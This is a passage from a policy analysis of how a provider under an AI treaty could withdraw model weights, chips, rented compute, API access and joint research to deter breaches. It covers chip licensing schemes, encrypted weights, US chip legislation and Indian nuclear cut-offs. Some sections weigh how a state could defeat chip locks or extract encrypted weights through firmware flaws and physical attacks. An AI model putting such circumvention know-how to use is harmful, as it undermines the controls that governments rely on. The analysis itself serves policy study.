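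A provider cannot take back the training it has given, as nuclear suppliers also found, but the recipient may not manage to keep the people who were trained. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only one-fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022, and note that leading companies pay top researchers more than $1 million a year. A recipient could lose most of the value of a training programme without breaching the treaty, which gives honest governments a reason to ask for local research posts along with the training. Those posts are easier to withdraw if the provider pays the salaries, but once it stops paying, another employer, including the recipient's own secret project, could hire the researchers.

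### Delivered chips and rented chips

Chips in the recipient's own data centre keep working after a cut-off, unless they need a licence that expires. The provider can refuse further deliveries, repairs and software updates. The cluster shrinks as parts fail.

The chips also become less competitive. According to the Stanford figures in Gomes's paper, hardware costs have been falling by about 30% a year and energy efficiency has been improving by about 40% a year. If both rates held for three years, a competitor could buy the same computing power for about a third of the original price and get 2.7 times as much computation from each unit of electricity. Belfield relied on chips becoming outdated to keep states dependent on new deliveries, but this would hurt a company that sells AI services far more than a government trying to finish one forbidden model.

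Rented chips look much better for the provider. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce, compared renting chips with selling them. American export controls limited sales of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese organisations from renting the same chips over the internet. Heim and Egan advised against a blanket ban on such rentals. They proposed that cloud companies check the identity of any customer using more than a set amount of computation, initially 10^26 operations, and refuse to provide that much to organisations on a US restricted list. The government could widen the restriction later if the danger grew, because a cloud company can stop the supply at any stage.

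By 2026 many of the relevant chips were outside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech had been using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. The Chinese company Tencent had made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 chips. These rentals were legal under American law. Tan's account complicates each of the advantages that Heim and Egan listed:

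| What the provider wants to control | Exported chips | Rented chips, according to Heim and Egan | The difficulty Tan describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country uses them | Only the first destination | The cloud company can restrict access by location | Customers can hide their location or rent in a third country |
| Who uses them | Only the first buyer | The cloud company can keep checking identities | Shell companies can conceal the real customer |
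| What they are used for | No control after the sale | The cloud company can see how much computation each customer uses | A customer can spread a training run over several data centres |
| Whether use continues | No control without special hardware | The cloud company can stop it at any time | The government that wants it stopped may lack the legal power to order this |

The last difficulty matters most for a treaty. The United States could have restricted rentals by attaching conditions to the chips it allowed foreign data centres to buy, but by May 2026 it had not done so. Its export-control agency had few powers over remote use of data centres on US soil, though a bill to treat remote access as an export had passed the House of Representatives. Customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, so an operator there might have to break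 a contract to enforce a treaty between other countries.

Still, a rented chip can be switched off remotely, which nobody can do to an ordinary chip after delivery. Heim and Egan also warned that customers might divide their work among cloud companies, or move to less regulated countries if the United States acted alone. Their argument holds for a provider that owns the machines or has legal authority over the operator. A state that only designed or exported the chips has no such control unless it arranged for that control before delivery.

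Tan also sets out the argument that the United States should not use the control early because it can "pull this lever only once". A cut-off would push China to speed up its own chip production, so a second one would do less harm. The same could happen under a treaty that restores access after a suspension. A recipient that has lost its computing supply once will probably pay for a second source, even if it never intends another breach. A recipient can also make the provider hesitate to withdraw access if it has something valuable of its own to withhold. In 2025, China responded to wider American export controls by restricting exports of rare earths.

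#### What rented computing power leaves behind

A customer loses metered compute when the provider cuts off access, but can keep what it made with it. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their most advanced models. If the data centres closed the companies' accounts, both companies could keep any weights they had copied elsewhere. They would need other chips to run the models but would not have to retrain them.

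A recipient that loses access to rented chips during a training run keeps its progress if it has saved it outside the data centre. Suppose a run needs 10,000 rented chips for 100 days, and the provider cuts off access on day 90. The recipient could finish the remaining 100,000 chip-days of work in 100 days on 1,000 similar chips of its own, if the work divided evenly. After a cutoff on day 10, the same 1,000 chips would need 900 days. The threat of cutting off access weakens as the run continues, so a provider that wants to use it must detect a forbidden run early.

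A recipient keeps much less after losing computing power for running models. A hospital network that rents chips to read scans still needs them for each new scan, however many it has already read. This makes the "dedicated inference capacity" on O'Keefe's list of benefits better suited to enforcement than the same number of hours sold for training, although a recipient that wants its own AI industry will probably prefer the training hours.

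### API access

API access also has both lasting and daily uses. Suppose two government departments each spend $1 million a year on the same model. One uses it to answer citizens' questions. The other uses it to replace old software, a job that takes two years. If the provider cuts both off at the end of the second year, the first department's service stops that day, but the second has already replaced its software. The provider could therefore learn little about its leverage from spending alone. A government preparing a breach could shift its use towards finished code, engineering designs and translated archives before anyone noticed a change in its total spending.

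Staff also keep what they have learned. People who have spent a year checking a model's answers know which tasks they can safely hand over and how to catch mistakes. Much of this applies to other models, though what they learned about one model's peculiarities does not. The recipient may also have paid the provider to fine-tune a model on the recipient's documents. If the fine-tuned version exists only on the provider's computers, the recipient loses it when access ends but keeps the documents and can use them to adapt another model.

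#### Distillation

Distillation turns a service into something close to a transfer. A recipient that trains its own model on the provider's outputs can keep running and improving that model after the service is cut off. The distilled model is usually less capable than the original and, like copied weights, becomes outdated over time.

The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic have already accused Chinese companies of training on their models' outputs without permission. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes, because the developer holds the usage records and the accused company holds the training data. Even proof that a company had collected the outputs wouldn't show how much they improved its model, since the company would also have used its own data and methods.

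A treaty makes distillation harder to detect from request volume. Commercial developers can treat an unusual number of requests as suspicious, but a treaty provider has promised large-scale access to whole governments. A tax authority that sends millions of letters through a model may produce as much traffic as a team collecting outputs to train another model. The provider could limit the number of requests, but a limit tight enough to prevent distillation might also keep the authority from doing its work. It could instead offer narrower services, such as a tool that only classifies letters. Those outputs would be less useful for training another model, so the recipient could keep less, but the benefit would also be less attractive.

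Gomes lists legal liability and watermarks in a model's output among the defences against copying. Both mostly help after the copying has happened, and a government that has already decided to break a treaty has little to fear from a lawsuit in the provider's courts.

#### How far open models limit the loss

A recipient that never distilled anything can download an open-weight model. If it then loses API access, it loses only the advantage the provider's model has over the best open one. Gomes recounts that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model said to rival leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. The framework by Tse and colleagues is specifically for open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in risk-relevant abilities.

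The compliance condition can be used to work out how far open models must lag behind closed ones for a treaty to deter breach. Suppose the best closed model becomes more useful to a recipient by 2 units each year, and the best open model follows the same path some months later. With a six-month lag, API access is always worth 1 unit a year more than the open model. Under the earlier assumptions (a gain from breach of 4, a 50% chance of a cut-off and a discount factor of 0.9), this advantage had to be at least 0.89 to deter breach if the cut-off was permanent and 3.28 if it lasted three years, so a six-month lag would be enough only with the permanent cut-off.

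| Lag of the best open model | Yearly advantage of API access | Does a permanent cut-off deter? | Does a three-year cut-off deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | No | No |
| 6 months | 1 | Yes | No |
| 12 months | 2 | Yes | No |
| 24 months | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The break-even points are a little over five months for a permanent cut-off and almost twenty months for a three-year one. These numbers depend on invented values, but the relation between them does not. If the lag halves, so does the penalty, and a new open model from a company outside the treaty can cause this however well the provider runs its own service.

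A lag in months can also understate the loss. If only the closed model does a task reliably enough for a hospital to depend on it, a hospital that loses access can't use AI for that task until an open model is reliable enough. The recipient also needs somewhere to run the replacement. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI uses. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. A country without them could run a small model on ordinary servers or rent chips abroad, but either would probably be a poorer fallback than running a large model on its own machines.

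An API cut-off would hurt countries with few chips the most, although they are the least able to train a forbidden model. A state with large clusters can run the best open model at once and may be able to improve it. The threat of losing API access deters such a state only if the provider's model can do something that open models can't.

If the treaty barred members from publishing weights above a certain level of ability, open models would fall further behind closed ones, and losing API access would become a heavier penalty. Members that rely on open models to avoid depending on foreign providers would then be worse off even while they complied, because the open models available to them would be weaker.

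### A place in joint research

When a state loses its place in a joint project, its researchers lose access to unpublished results and stop working with the other teams. They keep their skills and what they have learned from everything they have already read. It is hard to test whether that is enough for them to keep producing good work, because governments rarely exclude whole groups of scientists from international research, although the First World War was an exception.

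*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines the period after 1914, when the First World War divided most of the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library 26 days after publication. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 and none in 1920 or 1924.

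The first part of the study used references in papers published in 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930. The share of references going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to references to research from the author's own country. References to foreign research from before the war did not fall in this way, so scientists were apparently still willing to cite enemies whose work they knew, which makes political hostility an unlikely cause of the drop. They kept using the research they already had but lacked the work that came after it.

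In the second part, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 to test whether their output suffered. They compared fields that had relied on the enemy camp's best work before the war with fields that had relied on their own country's. Among American biochemists, 32% of references to frontier research had been to work from the enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with only 6% among American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers relative to the biologists. The output of physicists in Italy, who had been among the most dependent on the enemy camp's research, fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field that had cited only its own country's frontier research.

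Access to the very best foreign work mattered most. Reliance on the top 1% of research, ranked by later citations, was associated with a decline about twice as large as reliance on the top 3%. The output of the most productive scientists also fell by far more papers than that of less productive ones. Exclusion from a leading project under an AI treaty would probably follow the same pattern, hurting a country's best laboratories but making little difference to a university that teaches established methods.

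Because war affects science in other ways too, the study compared different fields within the same camp and year, accounted for war deaths, and left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. The result held each time. It is less certain that the decline came from losing contact with the enemy camp in particular rather than with foreign scientists in general. Scientists who had relied on foreign allies also seemed to publish less, though that decline was not statistically significant, and the study could not clearly distinguish the two declines in its main analysis.

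There is also reason to expect a smaller effect today. The war delayed journals as well as ending meetings, but a researcher excluded from a joint AI project can still read public papers the day they appear. The loss would be closer to the historical one if the project kept its results secret, as a frontier project with security rules might.

The most useful finding for deterrence is that the affected scientists had still not regained their relative output by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. A suspension from joint research could therefore set a recipient back for longer than it formally lasts, whereas the loss from an API suspension ends when the provider restores access. This would make a three-year exclusion from joint research a stronger threat than the earlier calculation for a three-year cut-off suggests.

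Withdrawing the benefit would also hurt the provider. The United States and Italy were both Allied countries, and Allied scientists organised the boycott, so the biochemists and physicists in these examples were on the side that imposed it. Allied resolve weakened over time. International conferences excluded German scientists completely in 1919, but only about half still did so in 1924 and 1925. A joint AI project that depended on the violator's researchers would have the same reason to let them back in early.

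### Money

Cash already paid is the easiest benefit to keep. Apart from inflation, it does not lose value over time as model weights and chips do, and it can buy whichever replacement turns out to be best. For example, a recipient could use last year's grant to rent computing power from a supplier outside the treaty. Cash therefore leaves the recipient better off if any other benefit in the package is withdrawn. Donated training and datasets also help, but to a lesser degree.

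A provider can stop future payments, which does the most harm when the recipient has already committed the money. If a government pays 500 teachers out of an annual grant and the grant ends, it has to find the money elsewhere or dismiss them. If it used the grant to build a laboratory, it keeps the building, and only its plans for another are affected. As with computing power and API access, how much the provider can take away depends on how the recipient uses the benefit.

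### The benefits side by side

The table below assumes ordinary chips and unencrypted weights. The speeds in its last column are judgements based on the evidence above, and only some rest on measurements.

| Benefit | What stops at the cut-off | What stays | How fast the remainder loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | New versions, corrections and technical help | A working copy, if the recipient has chips to run it | Scarcity disappears within months or a few years; usefulness for routine work lasts much longer |
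| Training methods | Updates and advice | Documents and code | Gradually, as methods improve; the documents may be worth little without experienced people |
| Trained researchers | New courses and visits to the provider's laboratories | The skills of those who remain in the country | Slowly while they keep practising; at once if they emigrate |
| Delivered chips | Further deliveries, repairs and updates | The working cluster | Competitiveness falls noticeably within three years; the ability to finish one training run lasts longer |
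| Metered compute | All use of the provider's machines | Models already trained and other saved results | Trained models age like weights |
| API access | New answers and any customised model on the provider's computers | Finished code and designs, staff experience, distilled models | Finished work can last for years; distilled models age like weights |
| Joint research | Unpublished results, meetings and shared work | Skills, contacts and earlier results | Output fell sharply after 1914 and had not recovered by 1930 |
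| Money | Payments still to come | Cash and whatever it has bought | Cash loses value only through inflation; purchases vary |

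## Technical ways to make delivered chips and weights withdrawable

Several research groups propose making chips and weights depend on the provider even after delivery. The chips would stop working unless they received a new permission every few weeks, and the model files would open only with a key that must be renewed. The recipient would keep the equipment in its own data centre but could use it only while the provider kept issuing permissions and keys.

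Such a mechanism could reduce the expected gain from a breach as well as add to the penalty. A recipient that loses API access can still finish a forbidden training run on its own chips, but if those chips stop working, it has to find others. In the earlier example of a permanent cut-off, the benefit had to be worth at least 0.89 a year more than the fallback. If stopping the chips halved the expected gain, 0.44 would be enough. This assumes that the mechanism works on a machine in the violator's possession.

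### A chip licence that runs out

In January 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two American think tanks, outlined an idea called offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned it into a specific design. The design relies on digital signatures. A regulator holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign files. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. Under a treaty, the provider or a joint body would act as the regulator, and the licence would work like this:

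1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity number and stores it where the owner can't easily change it. Otherwise one licence could unlock thousands of chips.
2. The owner sends these numbers to the regulator, along with any details it requires, such as the chips' location and purpose. An email would do, so the chips can stay off the internet.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
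4. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature and the identity number, and accepts only a licence number higher than any it has used before, so the owner can't use a licence twice. It then adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
6. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. Without one, it does no more computation.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days.

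The regulator can cut a recipient off by issuing no more licences. This requires no connection to the chips and no shutdown signal that the recipient could block. The disadvantage is that the chips keep running until their current licences expire.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. This processor would block the chip unless the owner regularly installed new firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, for example every three months. Suppose a forbidden run takes 100 days, and inspectors discover it on day 10, just after an update. With a 90-day interval, the chips keep working until day 100 and the run finishes. With eight-day licences, they stop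 by day 18.

Shorter licences use up a chip's memory sooner. In Petrie's design, the chip records each licence it uses in memory that can't be rewritten, and it may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If a chip with 60 spare bits used one per licence and had to last five years, each licence would have to cover a month. A government planning a breach could also stockpile licence files instead of loading them. Petrie's remedy is attestation, a cryptographic proof from a chip about what hardware and software it is running. The proof would also cover the licences the chip had used, and the regulator would issue a new licence only after seeing that the chip had used the previous one.

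*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes the option of letting a chip without a licence continue at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could revert to a simple set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. Under that limit, a hospital could keep running a small model on chips that the government could no longer combine for a large training run. This would be a weaker penalty than a full shutdown because the recipient would lose less, but it would still obstruct the forbidden run. Governments might also accept it more readily.

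#### What a state could do with the chips

A recipient that physically holds the chips could try to defeat the licence by interfering with the meter, finding a flaw in the firmware, or obtaining the regulator's private key. Kulp and colleagues suggest making tampering harder by having chips compare several meter readings. Petrie acknowledges that a version delivered only as a firmware update would be open to physical attacks, though these might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

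The security of a chip lock depends heavily on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Suppose unlocking one chip takes a technician a day and costs $5,000. For 10,000 chips worth $250 million, a team of 50 would need 200 days and $50 million. That delay is useful, but a government might well pay that much. If the team instead finds a firmware flaw that it can exploit with a file, it can unlock all 10,000 chips for little more than the cost of unlocking one. The manufacturer can fix the flaw in the next firmware release, but a recipient that has stopped cooperating won't install it.

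A government with years to prepare could practise unlocking a few chips before the breach and unlock the rest afterwards. FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to prevent this. If it detected tampering, it would erase the chip's secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. A chip that had lost its keys could no longer attest, so the provider would have a reason to send inspectors. Petrie and colleagues think early versions would probably need occasional inspections in any case.

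CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warns that designers of commercial chip protections don't usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Burga would therefore use such mechanisms for exports to allies and neutral countries but not to China or Russia. The same limit seems sensible for a treaty. An expiring licence could probably restrain a state with few chip engineers for long enough to be useful. It might delay a major power by only some months, and a state that can manufacture its own AI chips can make them without the licence mechanism.

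### Weights that open only on approved chips

Encryption could make a model file depend on the provider in a similar way. Petrie and colleagues propose that a FlexHEG device encrypt a model's weights before they leave it, so that only particular other devices can decrypt them. With renewable keys, the arrangement would work roughly like this:

1. The provider sends the recipient an encrypted copy of the weights, which is useless without the key.
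2. The recipient's chip sends back an attestation, signed with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The provider checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of genuine chips. It also checks that the chip is running approved software, which keeps the model's safeguards on and can't export the weights.
4. The provider sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
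5. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory and uses them to answer the recipient's requests.
6. After a set time or amount of work, the chip erases the key and has to attest again. If the provider doesn't answer, the recipient is left with the encrypted file.

Without the last step, the recipient can't copy the model but can use it for as long as the chips last. Petrie and colleagues suggest this arrangement for easing tensions between rivals. A leading state could give another "irrevocable private black box access" to its model, which the other state could use but not alter or pass on. That might reassure a rival, but the provider couldn't withdraw the access later.

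The recipient would have more privacy than with an API, because its requests would stay in its own data centre. Some governments might accept a renewable key for that reason. But the provider would no longer see how much the recipient used the model or for what, so distillation would be even harder to detect.

Encrypted weights are also more vulnerable than licensed chips to an attacker with time, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt to break into a chip has a 1% chance of working, and a government sacrifices 200 chips at a cost of $5 million. On average it would unlock two chips, which would be almost useless for a large training run. But if each chip held a complete set of weights and the attempts were independent, the government would have an 87% chance of extracting at least one readable copy. It could then duplicate that copy and run it on any suitable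 hardware.

A provider should expect a capable state to eventually extract usable weights from any encrypted model it receives. The provider could deliver older models in encrypted form and keep the newest on its own computers. By the time anyone extracted an old model, open models might already match it.

### Sharing the power to sign

If a single state signs every licence, it can cut off a recipient over an unrelated quarrel, or keep renewing the licences of an ally that has broken the rules. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. He intends this mainly to protect against a stolen key, but it would also limit what any one government could do.

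Suppose five states each hold a private key and every chip stores the five matching public keys. The chip accepts a licence only if it has valid signatures from at least three of them. If one or two states refuse to sign, the others can still renew the licence, so a cut-off takes three refusals. Other thresholds divide the power differently:

| Signatures needed out of five | Refusals needed for a cut-off | If the recipient is one of the five |
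|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | It can renew its own licences with one friend |
| 3 | 3 | It needs two friends |
| 4 | 2 | It needs three friends |
| 5 | 1 | It needs everyone, and any state can cut it off alone |

A three-out-of-five rule can make a cut-off more likely after a proven breach, and a wrongful cut-off less likely, than relying on a single provider. In the earlier examples, a provider had a 60% chance of acting on a proven breach and a 10% chance of wrongly cutting off a compliant recipient. If each of the five states had the same chances and decided independently, at least three would refuse about 68% of the time after a proven breach and less than 1% of the time when the recipient was compliant. But governments don't decide independently. If all five followed the same powerful ally, the figures would return to 60% and 10%.

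The firmware needs the same protection as the licences. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains the public key the chip uses to check licences. A manufacturer acting on its government's orders could therefore replace the key or remove the licensing, no matter how many states signed the licences. Petrie and colleagues avoid this in one version of FlexHEG by requiring several key states, or a large majority of participants, to sign every change to the rules. They would also make the design open source and let the participating states monitor production.

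Because a licence expires unless it is renewed, a deadlock among the signatories would have the same effect on a chip as a deliberate cut-off. If three of the five states stopped signing because of a war or an unrelated dispute, compliant recipients would also lose the use of their chips. To guard against this, the signatories could issue a few months' licences in advance, but a state planning a breach would receive the same reserve.

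### What existed by late 2026

Chipmakers already sell many of the parts needed to make chips withdrawable. According to Nvidia documentation quoted by Petrie, the H100 checks that its firmware is genuine and blocks older versions. From this he estimated in 2024 that a basic licence might take three months to develop and a more robust one six. CNAS notes that some firms offer "operating licenses" that can remotely deactivate certain chip features. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider new hardware, parts added to existing machines, and changes to firmware alone. But according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the complete FlexHEG device was still "conceptual". Its designers expected the physical security and verification software to take several years to develop.

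Nvidia went furthest with tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which became generally available in May 2026, collects data from servers and sends it to a service Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the collection as read-only, so the software can report on a chip but not stop it. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software also uses attestation to confirm the hardware is genuine. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to install the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

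| Mechanism | Available by late 2026 | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Firmware checks; licences for certain features of some chips | A licence for a whole AI chip, renewed under a treaty |
| Tamper-proof enclosure | Commercial security hardware, not designed to resist a state | An enclosure with a guarantee processor that rival states would trust |
| Encrypted weights | Encryption and attestation on some AI chips | Treaty keys that a provider can decline to renew |
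| Location checks | Fleet Intelligence, on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips | A chip that stops when it leaves an approved area |

Encrypted weights were perhaps the closest to practical use, because AI companies want to protect their models from theft anyway. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that the hardware encryption on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over several chips, which the largest models require, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. A US rule of January 2025 would have required some foreign data centres to let users reach the weights of controlled models only through a narrow interface. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and moved to rescind it.

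### Instalments, spare parts and provider-run data centres

A provider can also deliver ordinary chips in instalments. Suppose it promises 10,000 chips in five yearly deliveries of 2,000. A recipient that commits a breach after the first delivery loses 8,000 chips, but one that waits until after the fourth loses only 2,000. If a forbidden run needs 6,000 chips, the recipient has enough after the third delivery. The threat to stop deliveries is therefore weakest when the recipient is best able to commit the breach. Deliveries with no end date would always leave the recipient something to lose, but its stock of older chips would keep growing.

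Some machines depend on updates and repairs more than others. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* discusses a rumour that the United States had built a secret kill switch into the F-35 fighter. The aircraft has none, but it needs constant maintenance, software updates and American data for mapping and targeting. An AI chip in an isolated data centre needs much less. If 5% of a cluster's chips failed each year and the recipient couldn't replace them, 86% would still work after three years. The recipient could also buy spare parts before the breach. Withholding updates would leave the cluster more exposed to hackers, but it would not stop a training run unless the chips were designed to require updates, as in FlexHEG.

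Chipmaking machines depend more on their suppliers than chips do. The Match Act, an American bill, would restrict sales of these machines to China, and an earlier version would also have stopped companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing machines they had already sold. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in late 2026 lawmakers replaced the servicing ban with a requirement for US permission. A treaty could similarly make servicing depend on a permission that can be revoked, but this would work only against the few states with advanced chip factories.

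A provider can instead build a data centre in the recipient's territory and run it with its own staff. The recipient's data stay in the country and its users get quick answers, while the provider owns the machines and can close an account as it would with ordinary cloud rental. This needs no new type of chip. However, the host government can seize the building by force, so the provider might want the machines to become useless if that happened. Petrie and colleagues describe a makeshift way to do this with locks, seals, cameras and sensors. If the sensors detected unauthorised entry, the system would erase its memory and could also wipe the software it needs to start. Expiring licences would also help, since a government that seized the machines could run them only until the licences ran out, unless it found a way round them.

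### The dispute over remote disabling

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia's remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a blog post the next month, its chief security officer, David Reber, opposed adding any kill switches, arguing that a permanent control built into the hardware would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s whose built-in government access turned out to have security flaws.

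Offline licensing avoids part of this objection because the chip receives no shutdown command. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue free licences but could not use the key to switch off anyone's chips. To do that, an attacker would have to interrupt the supply of licences until the owners' reserves ran out. CNAS also points out that security hardware need not resemble the Clipper chip. iPhones, for example, contain a module that blocks unauthorised software while protecting the user's privacy.

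Compulsory firmware updates are harder to defend, because whoever signs them could use one to add a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues considered a permanent bottom layer of firmware that would reject such changes, but concluded that this was probably infeasible in early versions. They suggest that the best way to protect owners may be to use FlexHEG only for verification, without forced updates. They would perhaps also let owners choose to bind their chips to a rule that the owners could not remove for a set period. A recipient that did this would tie its own hands, in Kronman's sense. The rule could prevent a forbidden run, but the provider would have no service to withdraw.

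Beijing's complaint was also about power, and other governments have reason to share it. Kellerman argues that chips the United States could track and disable would represent "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America." Shared signing would address this concern better than a promise of restraint, as long as the states sharing the keys were not all close allies of the United States. But American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the other signatories would still need to verify that the delivered chips matched the published design.

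Customers might also buy chips without such controls. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, says that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. He fears a repeat with AI chips and notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales are weak evidence of how buyers would react to a licence, since American rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China altogether.

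Supporters of tighter controls reply that American chips are much better. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, quotes a former US official's estimate that American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If that is right, many states might accept a licence to get them. A smaller advantage would make the offer less attractive and the fallback better.

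#### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, the main legislation in this dispute, is mostly about smuggling. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) would have required exporters to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed users or been tampered with. The government would then have assessed whether to require further mechanisms, which critics worried could include remote shutdown.

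Later drafts addressed that worry. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, directs the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Exporters could comply through location checks, on-site audits, or regular confirmation from an American company that keeps the chips under its continuous control. The last option would suit provider-run data centres.

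The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the final defence bill with minimal changes, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad weakens that objection to tracking, but not to remote disabling.

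If the Act becomes law, the Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The parties to a treaty would need such a record to notice when chips were moved to a secret data centre. But the Act would not require the chips to stop working after a breach, so a provider that wanted expiring licences would need a separate law or a condition in the contract of sale.

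## What nuclear supply cut-offs achieved

Governments have withdrawn nuclear supplies from one another since the 1970s, so nuclear cooperation provides the longest record of the penalty an AI treaty would need. Suppliers handed over reactors, designs and training once, then kept delivering enriched fuel and spare parts for years. India received all of these, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, and then lost much of its foreign support.

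### The reactor Canada could not take back

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS. *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canadian reactor sales, puts the reactor's cost at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as foreign aid. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but nobody inspected it. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, notes that international safeguards (inspections and accounting of nuclear material) did not exist when Canada sold the reactor.

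A running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. To use the plutonium in a bomb, a state has to separate it from the spent fuel, a chemical process called reprocessing. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, reports that India built a reprocessing plant between 1958 and 1964 with equipment from the United States and Europe, and that American training helped considerably. The device India exploded in 1974 contained plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India called the explosion peaceful but has since admitted testing a weapon design, according to Carnegie Endowment (2006).

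Canada suspended cooperation after India's nuclear test. It formally ended the relationship in May 1976, after talks about stricter safeguards failed, according to a chronology by David Martin. The CIRUS reactor kept running because India could replace its original fuel from Canada and the United States with Indian uranium, so Canada had little left to withhold. The reactor went on to produce much of the plutonium for India's weapons.

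India closed CIRUS in 2010, fifty years after it started up. The Deccan Herald reported that India did so to honour a commitment in a new nuclear agreement with the United States. The offer of new benefits therefore led India to close a reactor that it had kept after losing earlier benefits, although by then India had a larger research reactor of its own.

India used Canada's designs for longer than it used the reactor. Carnegie notes that many of India's power reactors, including some still being planned in 2006, are based on the Canadian CANDU design. Indian engineers had drawings, training and working examples to learn from, whereas the Soviet designers who copied the American bomb had only Klaus Fuchs's description.

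### The fuel the United States could stop

Tarapur, a power station north of Bombay, depended much more on its supplier. General Electric built two reactors there, which began commercial operation in October 1969 and ran on enriched uranium. Under a thirty-year agreement from 1963, the United States agreed to supply this fuel, and India agreed to use no other at the station and to accept safeguards on the fuel. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, set out these terms in a statement to parliament (1981).

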